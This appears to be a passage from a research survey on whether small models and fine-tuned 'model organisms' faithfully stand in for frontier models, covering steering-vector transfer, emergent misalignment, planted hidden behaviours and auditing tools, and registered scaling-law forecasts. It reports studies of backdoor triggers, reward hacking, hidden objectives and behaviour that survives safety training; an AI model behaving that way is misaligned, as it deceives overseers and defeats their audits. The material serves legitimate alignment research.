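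A vector borrowed from a small model is naturally compared with a native vector, one derived in the large model itself. Oozeer and colleagues made this comparison in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), and Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, including Oozeer, summarize the results in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*. The main example was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. A vector from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model cut the response to the trigger from about 100 percent to below 5 percent in a 1.5-billion Qwen model and a 3-billion Llama model, within two points of native vectors. Across seven behaviours, borrowed vectors typically came within 5 to 10 percent of native ones.

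Oozeer and colleagues' map was an autoencoder, a small nonlinear network. According to Bello and colleagues, they trained it on the same data from which they derived the vectors, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add an offset. Bello and colleagues' own affine map worked well. On most of their multiple-choice tasks, the borrowed and native vectors changed the 9-billion-parameter model's answers in highly correlated ways. Training a map on general text is the stricter test, because the text isn't chosen for the behaviour in question. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) carried vectors between models with a simple rotation, and the borrowed vectors scored 5.6 points below native ones on average.

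Results with larger models are less regular. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that change how often models that can call software tools propose a harmful call. They fitted their maps on harmless inputs only. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of responses with a harmful call.

| Models | Small model, own direction | Large model, borrowed direction | Large model, native direction |
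|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 and 27 billion | +59.4 | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral-3, 8 and 14 billion | about +6 | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 and 70 billion | +24.3 | +27.5 | +76.8 |

The comparison is rough because the first column uses directions estimated in one language and the others use directions from five. The small models' responses resemble the large models' responses to borrowed directions. But native directions, found by repeating the whole procedure in each large model, had almost no effect in Qwen and three times the small model's effect in Llama. Bonás and colleagues chose the strength separately for each direction, and Llama's native direction was applied at twice the strength of the borrowed one, so tuning may explain part of the gap.

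As a control, Bonás and colleagues shuffled the labels showing which prompts had led to harmful calls and computed a new direction from them. This direction raised harmful calls in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 46.5 points, more than the direction borrowed from the small model did. Random directions had almost no effect. Because the shuffled-label direction had the larger effect, the increase from the borrowed direction is weak evidence that it captures anything specific to harmful calls.

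### A direction carried to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used the largest target model of these studies. It used maps fitted on text that both models had processed, and a direction from Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model spend less time rechecking its work.

| | 1.7 billion | 8 billion | 30 billion | 235 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, relative to the model's own activity | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
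| Tokens saved on school competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.2% | 31.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| Change in accuracy on those questions, in points | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Change in accuracy on harder competition problems, in points | −7.0 | −3.2 | −5.4 | −5.6 |

The savings are so similar across models partly because of Vitenko's tuning rule. For each larger model, the rule excluded strengths that reduced accuracy too much on a separate set of questions, then chose the remaining strength whose saving was closest to the small model's. The close match is therefore poor evidence that the effect is equally large at every model size. The evidence that the method shortens answers is stronger, because random directions sent through the same maps made them 3.5 to 7.2 percent longer.

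There is also no rule for predicting the right strength, which falls from 1.00 to 0.75 and then doubles. By the definition of faithfulness used here, the small model gives the sign of the effect, but the conversion to a larger model still requires experiments on the larger model.

The accuracy loss on hard problems is more informative, because the tuning was not designed to match it. The small model correctly predicted that steering would reduce accuracy on these problems, although the 8-billion-parameter model lost significantly less. The easier questions gave little indication of this harm, because the larger models answered at least 97.8 percent of them correctly before steering.

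Vitenko also built vectors by the usual method of subtracting averages. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a vector built in that model cut token use by 26.7 percent, while one transferred from the small model cut it by 22.0 percent, about a sixth less.

### Claims about proprietary models

Upadhyay and colleagues propose that laboratories should release small versions of their frontier models. Their proposal rests on the claim that interventions found in small open models "reliably transfer to their much larger, proprietary counterparts". For steering, they cite experiments by Oozeer and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, in which the largest steered models had 3 and 8 billion parameters respectively. They expect a steering vector from a model with a billion parameters to work in one with 70 or even 700 billion.

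Their summary of Lee and colleagues is also more favourable than the original. It says that vocabulary vectors nearly match across models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with correlations above 0.9, but leaves out the larger Llama models' input vectors and the Gemma family. This is also a reason for some caution about their figures for Oozeer and colleagues.

Later experiments have used models with 70 and 235 billion parameters, though still only open ones. Bello and colleagues ask whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion, 700 times its size. Vitenko's largest target was about 140 times the size of its source.

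The main obstacle is access to the large model, and larger open targets would not remove it. Fitting a map from text requires the large model's internal activity, and Lee and colleagues' shortcut requires its output vectors. Choosing the strength requires trying the vector on the large model. Bonás and colleagues and Sudakov and colleagues both acknowledge that their methods need such access. Someone who has it can usually derive a vector from the large model itself, so borrowing one from a small model mainly saves effort. Borrowing can also help when the large model rarely shows the behaviour and so supplies few examples. An outsider can show that vectors carry over between open models, but has to assume that they would also carry over to a closed one.

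### Emergent misalignment in small models

Researchers can compare fine-tuning across sizes without a map between the two models, because they can train both on the same examples. The most discussed case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, in large models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code.

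Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, where earlier work had used 32 billion (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*). With new training data, such as bad medical advice, 99 percent of the models' answers were coherent, up from 67 percent. Coherence matters for small models because fine-tuning can easily make them produce garbled text, which no judge can sensibly call aligned or misaligned. The misalignment appeared in three model families and under several training methods, including one that changed the weights along a single direction.

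This shows that small models can become emergently misaligned, but not that they do so at the same rate as large ones. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues found rates below 10 percent in Llama and Gemma models trained on advice about extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 27.3 percent after fine-tuning on sports data, 26.8 percent after medical data and 34.5 percent after financial data. The two sets of figures come from different test questions, which may account for the whole gap.

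Low rates of misaligned answers are also hard to attribute to harmful training data. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* describes fine-tuning on harmless statements of preference. A judge then counted 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 percent) as misaligned for one dataset and 47 of 1,039 (4.5 percent) for another. The paper cites a rate of 4.0 percent for models trained on insecure code. A small model that gives misaligned answers 5 percent of the time may therefore be reacting to unusual fine-tuning in general.

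Another objection is that the new training data resemble the test questions more than insecure code does. Bad medical advice and the test questions are both in plain English, and in both a person asks what to do. If so, the small models didn't have to generalize as far. Defenders reply that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending a pyramid scheme is still a large step. Even if they are right, comparing a large model trained on code with a small one trained on advice changes both the data and the model size. A fair comparison would use the same data at both sizes and subtract the rate of misaligned answers that harmless fine-tuning produces at each.

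Size can also change how well a trained behaviour lasts. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that planted behaviour survived safety training best in their largest models, so testing only small models would have made the safety training look more effective than it was.

### The same response for different reasons

Two models can respond similarly to a steering vector even when tools built for the small model recover little of what is happening in the large one. Vitenko's direction came from a pair of networks that turn a model's internal state into a written explanation and then rebuild the state from the text. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rebuilt states captured 63 percent of the variation on ordinary web and chat text. Through the fitted maps, they captured 33 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and 39 percent for the 30-billion-parameter one. The explanations gave little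 information about where the larger models would behave differently from the small one. Steering still worked, so successful steering is weak evidence that an analysis of the small model's reasoning also describes the large one's.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests detecting a concept and steering with it separately in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For one concept, directions transferred from another model kept 82 to 92 percent of the detection ability of the model's own directions, but only 30 to 79 percent of their steering effect. For sentiment, a direction transferred from Llama to Qwen kept 93 percent of the steering effect, more than it kept of the detection ability. The mapping between models may cause part of the loss, but a researcher who had validated a transfer method on sentiment would still have been too optimistic about the other concept.

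Fine-tuning can depend on details of a particular model too. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text written by another model with that trait, even though the text has no apparent connection to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested steering vectors for ten traits and found that they improved predictions most reliably on text from the model that supplied the vector. The paper concludes that subliminal learning relies on parts of the vector that are specific to one model. A small model might therefore fail to pick up a trait from a dataset that would pass it to the frontier model it stands in for.

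In a stronger test, the researcher would choose the map and a rule for the steering strength using one group of behaviours, then apply both unchanged to other behaviours, with shuffled-label directions as a control. Vitenko's maps would meet this standard, since they came from general text, but the strengths would not, because they came from trials of the same behaviour in each target.

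## Testbeds made by planting a behaviour in an existing model

Model organisms are models that researchers fine-tune to show a chosen behaviour, and they can be large. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 organisms with 14 hidden behaviours, and its main results come from versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The faithfulness of such a testbed is in doubt because short, narrow training produced the behaviour. Researchers mostly use organisms to test whether a tool can detect a hidden behaviour. For that purpose, an organism is faithful if the tool would do equally well on a model that had developed the behaviour without anyone planting it.

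### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, give several reasons for doubt. Narrow examples do not constrain behaviour outside their topic, so that behaviour can change in odd ways. The topic may also become salient everywhere, and what the model has learned may be fragile. Slocum had seen this salience in models trained on false facts, which brought up those facts in only loosely related conversations.

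*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planting a behaviour leaves traces in a model's internal activity, using 33 organisms built on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each organism and its original on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the planted behaviour, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activity at each of the first five tokens. The average difference still revealed the behaviour. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, it translated into words such as "culinary". The researchers then gave these readings to a language model acting as an investigator. After at most five prompts to the models, it identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the organisms. An investigator without the readings identified it for 39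 percent after 50 prompts.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Minder and colleagues removed the constant difference from organisms built on three models. On average, the organisms built on all three then did worse on their fine-tuning text, and those built on two of them did better on ordinary text. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left few such traces or none. A tool that relies on these traces could do well on organisms and find nothing in a commercial model.

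Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the topic weakened the traces considerably. But it also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in one of the three models they tried, so the traces may have weakened partly because the planting was less successful.

### One quirk, seven training methods

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by matching how strongly their organisms showed the behaviour. They built 61 organisms from OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, two models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: it repeated false facts about baking, favoured Italian food, or mentioned submarines whenever the subject was military.

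They taught the quirks through sample conversations, through documents such as news articles that mention the quirk indirectly, or through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. They used each method with and without unrelated data, which gave six variants. For the seventh, they repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk worked into part of the data. This integrated variant comes closest to how a developer might introduce a quirk by accident. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the variants of a quirk showed it about equally often, with nearly all rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated variant's.

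One of their four detection tools was the logit lens. It scores each token by comparing its output vector with the state h of an earlier layer, a step that the model itself applies only to its final state:

score(t) = u_t · N(h)

Here u_t is the output vector of token t, and N is the rescaling the model applies before its last step. Ignoring N, if h is (2, 1) and the output vectors of "cake" and "tax" are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), then "cake" scores 2 and "tax" scores −1. If "cake" scores highly while the model is processing text about tax law, someone may have trained it on text about baking. Researchers can also apply the lens to the difference between an organism's state and the original model's.

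The Jacobian lens first corrects h for the typical effect of the later layers. The other two tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and steering with the activation difference.

How well the tools worked depended heavily on the training method, even though the variants of each quirk showed it about equally often. No training method consistently produced the variant that was easiest to detect. For steering and activation oracles, the integrated variant was almost always the hardest or second hardest. Changing the source of the training text also changed the results. Shuffling the data made little difference, but this was tested only on the baking quirk, which the tools rarely detected anyway.

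Szablewski and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a clean "student" model learns from an organism's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3 percent of the time in students, compared with 41.1 percent in organisms trained directly. The rate was 5.6 percent for students of DPO-trained organisms. The quirk may be harder to identify in students because they learn it from fairly ordinary answers, without the odd style of the original training text.

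Mixing in unrelated data was a less reliable remedy than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, it made the quirk harder to detect in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in four. The two studies used different data, but matching behaviour strength may also explain part of the disagreement.

The ranking of training methods often changed between OLMo and Gemma, although the two models are about the same size. This weakens the case for applying such a result to a frontier model. *AuditBench* found a similar problem at 70 billion parameters, where results from organisms trained on documents often failed to carry over to organisms trained on conversations. However, it did not match the organisms on how strongly they showed each behaviour.

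### Damage to the rest of the model

Planting a behaviour can also harm a model's other abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking an organism for this damage as well as for the planted behaviour. They compare each organism with its base model, which here means the finished chat model before the behaviour was planted.

| Criterion | How they measure it |
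|---|---|
| Behaviour installed | How often it appears with its trigger, and how often without |
| Knowledge kept | Score on the MMLU exam, and on questions from a specialist field where relevant |
| Chat quality kept | A language model's grades for answers to general requests |
| Natural reasoning | Whether a language model can tell the organism's written reasoning on mathematics problems from the base model's |
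| Natural activations | Share of words relevant to the planted behaviour among those read from the activation difference on web text |

They rescale the knowledge, chat and naturalness measures so that a score of 1 means indistinguishable from the base model. For natural reasoning, a score of 1 means the judge does no better than guessing.

Wang, Bau and Wallace tested 80 published model organisms built on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The organisms kept 85.7 percent of the base model's chat quality but scored only 46.7 percent on reasoning naturalness. If that scale is linear, the judge could pick out the organism's reasoning about 77 percent of the time. The organisms' makers had trained them to answer with a bare yes or no, which may account for much of the loss. When Wang and colleagues replanted the same rules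 with DPO, most of the loss disappeared.

Such damage may also change how well a detection tool works. Among 19 of the Lottery organisms, the logit lens did better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Because there are so few organisms, the 95 percent interval is wide, from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. It may still be too narrow, since it treats the organisms as independent although they share three quirks. Wang, Bau and Wallace acknowledge that the correlation does not establish cause.

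The relationship was less consistent in the 163 organisms they trained themselves, which were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with planted biases about patients' gender, age or race. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the racial bias in organisms that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in organisms that had kept more chat quality (−0.40). Researchers therefore can't correct the tool's score by a standard amount for a given level of damage to the organism.

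Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports a kind of damage that ordinary benchmarks can miss. The team measured preference coherence, which is high when a model's choices between outcomes fit a consistent set of preferences. Almost every organism they tested, including emergently misaligned models of several sizes, scored well below its base model on this measure, although most still did well on MMLU. Some also leaked their training text. Of 18,584 completions from *AuditBench* organisms built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 15.2 percent mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents. Of 300 sampled leaks, 41 percent were replies to prompts unrelated to AI.

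These are early results from two or three weeks of work, and some commenters on the post disputed them. One of *AuditBench*'s creators replied that they had trained the Qwen organisms without reasoning, which probably explains why one of them used its reasoning section properly only 56 percent of the time. *AuditBench*'s main results came from the Llama versions. Another commenter objected that models trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow instructions less well. The leaks are harder to explain in these ways. In the same discussion, another team described a tool that looks for text the organism finds much more likely than a reference model does. They said it found the planted behaviour in 73 percent of cases on *AuditBench*, more than any other tool. If the tool mostly picks up leaked training text, it could be useless on a model whose behaviour nobody planted.

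The evidence therefore suggests that traces of narrow training make a detection tool look better than it is, while damage to the model may make the tool look worse than it is.

### Merging an organism with its base model

To reduce the damage, Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend averaging the organism's weights with the base model's:

W = (1 − q)·W_base + q·W_organism

Each weight in the merged model is an average of the organism's and the base model's, with q as the organism's share, so q = 1 gives the original organism and q = 0 gives the base model. If a weight is 0.40 in the base model and 0.50 in the organism, q = 0.8 gives 0.48. One organism's age bias was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as before merging, but too rare at 0.6 or below. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 of the base model's towards 0.97, and reasoning naturalness rose from 0.91 towards 1.

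They also prefer DPO to training on example answers, and advise against mixing in general chat data unless there is another reason to do so. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the organism's reasoning easier to tell from the base model's, because the organism picked up the style of the added text. Their organisms had almost no readable traces even before mixing, so mixing could not have helped remove them.

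Some of the improvement in scores from merging is guaranteed, because most of the criteria measure distance from the base model, which merging reduces. The useful finding is that the planted behaviour lasted long enough for the other scores to recover.

A more serious problem is that the criteria compare the organism with its base model. A frontier model that learned to cheat on tests during reinforcement learning might also have developed an unusual style of reasoning. The criteria would rate a faithful copy of that model as unnatural, but would give a perfect score to an organism that cheated and otherwise matched its base model. Staying close to the base model rules out some obvious damage, but it is not evidence that the organism resembles a model that acquired the behaviour in ordinary training. Arcadia Alignment makes a related distinction between whether a behaviour could arise in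 a plausible training process and whether the resulting model otherwise behaves like one a developer would release. The criteria of Wang, Bau and Wallace mostly address the second question.

### Comparisons with behaviours nobody planted for research

Some models hide information because their developers trained them to. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. This censorship comes from commercial training, not from an experiment. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. To measure how much of it a method could bring out, the researchers collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model and asked 90 questions about them.

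One method for uncovering what a model hides in its answers is to have it write the user's next message. Casademunt and colleagues cite earlier reports that this worked on planted secrets, including *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), whose models hid things such as a secret word. On the censored models, the method produced less honest answers than simply asking. Sparse autoencoders had also helped to uncover planted secrets, but there was no evidence that they worked on the censored models. These are not controlled comparisons, because a single hidden word differs from a large body of political knowledge in more ways than how the model came to hide it.

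Other methods did work, such as showing the model 16 examples of truthful answers, or having it continue plain text without the usual chat format. Casademunt and colleagues found this on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, then confirmed it on three much larger censored models, including one with 397 billion. So the smaller models were faithful to the larger ones on whether these methods help, at least for this kind of censorship.

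A smaller experiment compared the two routes directly, using password-locked models, which perform badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers use these models to measure how much training it takes to recover a hidden ability. In a reply to Cloud and Slocum, one of the researchers behind this work said that on a toy task, the locked behaviour was more fragile when they added it by fine-tuning than when they trained the model from scratch. Their best guess was that the published results understate by a factor of 2 to 10 how many training examples are needed to recover the ability. This estimate is a first step towards a rule for converting results between the two routes, but it rests on one toy task.

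Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task, might allow a better comparison of planted and natural behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, follow up an Anthropic study in which models that learned to use such loopholes during reinforcement learning became misaligned more broadly. Researchers could fine-tune a copy of the model to use the same loopholes, match how often the two versions use them, and apply the same detection tools to both. Matching would matter because natural cases may be milder. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) contrasts misbehaviour that researchers induced in 80 exploitable training environments with a weaker form in released models that nobody had deliberately corrupted.

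### The case for planted behaviours

The main advantage of an organism is that the experimenter knows what is hidden in it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses organisms because the truth about natural misalignment is often unknown and other influences are hard to control. Casademunt and colleagues could check their models' answers against known facts, but nobody has a comparable list of a commercial model's hidden goals. Four teams investigated a model with a planted objective in an auditing game, which the 70B-scale organisms of *AuditBench* later extended. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the model was useful for evaluating auditing techniques.

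Realism may also be unnecessary for some purposes. Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, describes worst-case organisms, which researchers make as difficult as possible for the safety measure being tested. A measure that works on a case harder than any real one should also work on the real ones. A commenter objected that researchers can only hope their organism is harder, and Ward agreed that they need good reasons to think so. For tools that read a model's activations, the evidence often suggests that organisms are easier than real cases, since narrow fine-tuning can make a behaviour unusually easy to find.

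For organisms meant to resemble a future model, Ward suggests building several by independent methods and trusting the results that hold across them. The Lottery organisms often fail this demanding test. Szablewski and colleagues likewise recommend testing each tool on organisms made in several ways. Agreement would not prove that a result holds for a natural case, because all the methods could share a flaw.

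Cloud and Slocum themselves give some arguments for narrow fine-tuning. Developers let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, so the organism's training is realistic for those models. A future model's tendency to scheme might also be salient and fragile, as planted behaviours often are. Where researchers understand a phenomenon well enough, theory can justify applying a result to other kinds of training.

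The correlation with general knowledge is a reason to be cautious even about negative results. A tool that can't find a planted behaviour in a damaged organism might still find a natural one in a healthy model.

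## Predictions recorded before the large model is trained

In the prediction test, researchers must publish their forecast and method before the larger model finishes training, so nobody knows the right answer when the forecast is made. Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model, by contrast, know the right answer before they test.

### What people mean by a prediction

A researcher who fits a scaling curve after seeing all the results can choose the formula, leave out runs that look faulty, and pick the measure on which the curve looks best. People sometimes still say that such a curve predicts the losses of the runs it was fitted to.

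In a held-out test, like the one on the Pythia models, the researcher leaves the larger runs out of the fit, but those runs have already finished. Leaving them out makes the test much harder to pass by accident, but the researcher can still look up the true losses. Suppose a formula has a 10 percent chance of landing within 0.2 percent of the true loss by luck. A researcher who tries ten such formulas, with independent errors, has a 65 percent chance that at least one lands that close, and can report only that one.

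The accuracy of a prediction also depends on which runs are used for the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* covers midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on a more selective mixture of text. It fits curves to small runs and tests them on held-out runs at 10²¹ and 10²² arithmetic operations. Readers can change the cutoff for the runs included in the fit. Removing the largest of the small runs makes the held-out predictions worse, and removing more makes the fit collapse.

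Registering a prediction removes these choices but leaves others. A laboratory could register several forecasts and emphasize the most accurate one, or give a range so wide that the result will almost certainly fall within it. It could also fail to specify which text or checkpoint will be used to measure the loss. The forecasters usually run the training too, so they can intervene if the loss is falling too slowly, for example by lowering the learning rate early, which reduces the loss quickly. Publishing the training log during the run makes such interventions visible.

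### GPT-4 and the OLMo ladder

OpenAI made the best-known claim of this kind in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Its researchers fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and they reported that the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. They said they made this forecast shortly after the run started, without using partial results. They also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, leaving out the hardest ones. OpenAI published the forecasts together with the results, so outsiders cannot verify that the forecasts came first.

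In 2024, the developers of the open OLMo models tried to predict benchmark scores from a ladder of small models trained by one recipe. Their targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. For each target, they predicted the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, then converted that loss into a score. On four of eight tasks, the predictions for both models came within 2 points. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Scores on those four also varied considerably between neighbouring checkpoints, so part of the error came from variation in the targets' own scores. Both targets had already finished training, so this was a held-out test rather than a prediction recorded before training. It is still more useful than OpenAI's report for learning when such forecasts fail, because the OLMo developers published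 the misses.

### Delphi: a forecast across a 300-fold gap

Marin is an open project that publishes its code, data and training logs while its models train. *About Delphi*, the card for the largest model in Marin's Delphi suite, describes a recipe that turns a compute budget into a full set of training settings. It also describes the models trained with that recipe and a scaling law that uses the small models to predict the large ones.

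The small models form a grid. At each of several compute budgets, starting from 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, Marin trained models of different sizes and gave the bigger ones less text to keep total compute the same. The lowest loss at each budget gives one point on the scaling curve. Some models in the grid are far from the best balance of size and text. The model in Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* was trained on about one token per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest Delphi model.

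The curve describes only well-tuned models, so the recipe needs a rule for the learning rate. Marin's optimizer, a variant of Adam, holds the overall magnitude of each weight matrix at its starting value. This makes weight decay unnecessary, which leaves one setting fewer to convert between sizes. The learning rate follows a transfer rule of the same general kind as muP, with an extra factor for the length of training:

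(T₀/T)^0.3

T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. The factor is 0.74 for a run of 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the largest model's run of 628 billion, so the difference in length alone cuts the learning rate to about a quarter of its value in the shorter run.

Marin registered a forecast for the final loss of that largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and used about 10²³ operations. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and the actual loss was within 0.2 percent of it. Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that scaling laws predict the performance of models "300x larger" within 0.2 percent. This overstates the result because the forecast covered a single run, and because 300 times the compute means a model only about 17 times as large if training text grows in proportion to model size.

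Marin also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on these tests stay near chance below about 10²¹ training operations, so Marin first extrapolated a smoother measure. This was the log-probability of the answer choices for multiple-choice tests, and the error in bits per byte for tests where the model writes its own answer. Marin then converted this measure into a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to models outside the suite.

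The conversion can magnify an error or hide it. Take an invented curve for a test with four options, where x is the model's error on the right answers:

score = 25 + 65 / (1 + e^(8(x − 1)))

If the forecast for x is 1.00 and the true value is 1.02, the predicted score is 2.6 points too high. Around x = 1.5, where the model does little better than guessing, the same error changes the score by only 0.2 points. It is therefore much easier to predict correctly that a model will stay near chance than to predict a score in the middle of the range.

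The 0.2 percent figure applies only to loss. Even if the benchmark forecasts were as accurate, that accuracy would not come from the small models alone, because the conversion relies on models that other developers had already trained. Researchers could not fit the second curve for an ability that no finished model has.

### A registered loss of 2.252

Marin's next large run was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parallel blocks. The model had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active for any one token, and used about as much compute as the largest Delphi run. Liang (2026) wrote in May, in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, that the team had launched the run about a month earlier and registered a predicted loss of 2.252. According to Hall, the final loss was within 1 percent of the forecast, or between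 about 2.23 and 2.27. Backlist, the site that listed Liang's post, reported that the run beat the forecast, so the loss was presumably between about 2.23 and 2.252.

If the large model reaches a lower loss than predicted, that is good news about the model, but the prediction from the small models was still wrong. A loss 1 percent below the registered number is as large an error as one 1 percent above it. If every result below the number counted as a success, the best strategy would be to register a number that is too high. Someone judging the testbed should therefore ignore the direction of the error, though it may well matter to a developer deciding whether to pay for the run.

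In August 2026, Marin started training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens, a run with about 25 times the compute of either earlier one. On September 2, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that the team had publicly predicted the finished model's score on the Paloma benchmark. Paloma measures next-token error on text from many sources, so this is another forecast of loss. Hall wrote the next day that the run was in line with predictions. Pretraining finished on November 5, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026).

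At the time of the announcement, the run had been going for about two weeks and was roughly a sixth complete. Anyone who had watched it could have extrapolated the run's loss curve without using small models. A forecast tests the small models only if it is based on them alone, as OpenAI said its GPT-4 forecast was.

The recipe also changed during training. Dial's graph of the training loss marks an update to the data mixture, a second phase of the mixture, and two increases in the length of text the model reads at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. These changes matter only if the forecasters didn't plan for them. In that case the forecast was for a different recipe, so both a hit and a miss are harder to interpret. Paloma helps a little because its text stays the same while the training text gets easier or harder to predict.

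Developers sometimes have to change a recipe. When Marin scaled up its 8-billion-parameter recipe to 32 billion, training behaved as expected for about 70,000 steps, except that the loss spiked far more often than it had at 8 billion. Trial runs at 70 billion had also shown fewer spikes. The instability eventually forced the team to change the recipe during training. The team could not have foreseen this from a forecast of the final loss.

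### How good is an error of 0.2 percent?

On a loss of 2.25, an error of 0.2 percent is 0.0045 and an error of 1 percent is 0.0225. These percentages make the forecasts look better than they are, because the total includes the irreducible loss. If the irreducible loss is 1.35, as in Qin and colleagues' fit, only 0.90 of the total depends on the model and its training, and the two errors are 0.5 and 2.5 percent of that.

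Seed noise limits how accurate any forecast can be. If final losses vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.002, an error of 0.0045 is a little over two standard deviations, so the forecast was probably slightly off. If the standard deviation is 0.005, a second run of the same recipe could easily have differed from the first by that much. Unusually, outsiders can check which case applies to Delphi, because Marin released held-out models with several seeds at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations.

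A forecast without a range can be judged only by how close it came to the result, and the usual ranges are unreliable. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi point out that standard confidence intervals assume the formula is right and the errors are normally distributed. In a simulation with data resembling Pythia's, such intervals contained the true loss less often than they should have when the target model's compute was outside the range used to fit the formula.

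How small a forecast error needs to be depends on what the developer wants to decide. If loss falls roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, a 1 percent error in loss corresponds to about 20 percent of compute, and a 0.2 percent error to about 4 percent. Hall reports that the 129-billion-parameter run was 6.7 times as efficient as the dense Delphi recipe in theory, and 3.6 times in practice on Marin's chips. An error equivalent to 20 percent of compute can't reverse a difference that large, but it could easily reverse the 1.1× advantage that Wen and colleagues measured for the best optimizers at 1.2 billion parameters, unless the forecasts for both optimizers were wrong in the same direction.

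Magnusson and colleagues make a related criticism of how developers validate these methods. Developers typically train one large model on the recipe they chose and point to its good performance, or show that they predicted the results of a few large models closely. Neither shows that they chose correctly, because nobody trained the alternative. Marin's forecasts have the same limitation, since each was for a recipe Marin had already chosen.

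A good forecast should also beat a simple one. Suppose the best loss follows 1.6 + 1.9·C^(−0.1), where C is compute relative to the smallest budget. These constants are invented, but they give losses of a realistic size. Three small budgets, each ten times the last, produce losses of 3.50, 3.11 and 2.80, and a run with 333 times the compute of the third reaches 2.27. Assuming no improvement would give a forecast of 2.80, which is 23 percent off. Extending a straight line through the last two points on logarithmic axes would give 2.15, which is about 5 percent off. Across a gap of that size, an error of 1 percent is clearly better than the straight line, and 0.2 percent is very good. But for a run with only ten times the compute of the third, the straight line would miss by just over 1 percent, so a scaling law with an error of 1 percent would be almost no improvement.

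### Language models as forecasters

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, provide some measured baselines. They collected 682 real training runs, including some of Marin's, and asked language models and conventional methods to forecast them. A forecaster sees the first 20 percent of a run's curve along with its settings, a description and parts of the training code, and predicts the value at eight later points. The score compares the forecast with the naive guess that the curve will stay at its last observed value:

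skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of the naive guess)

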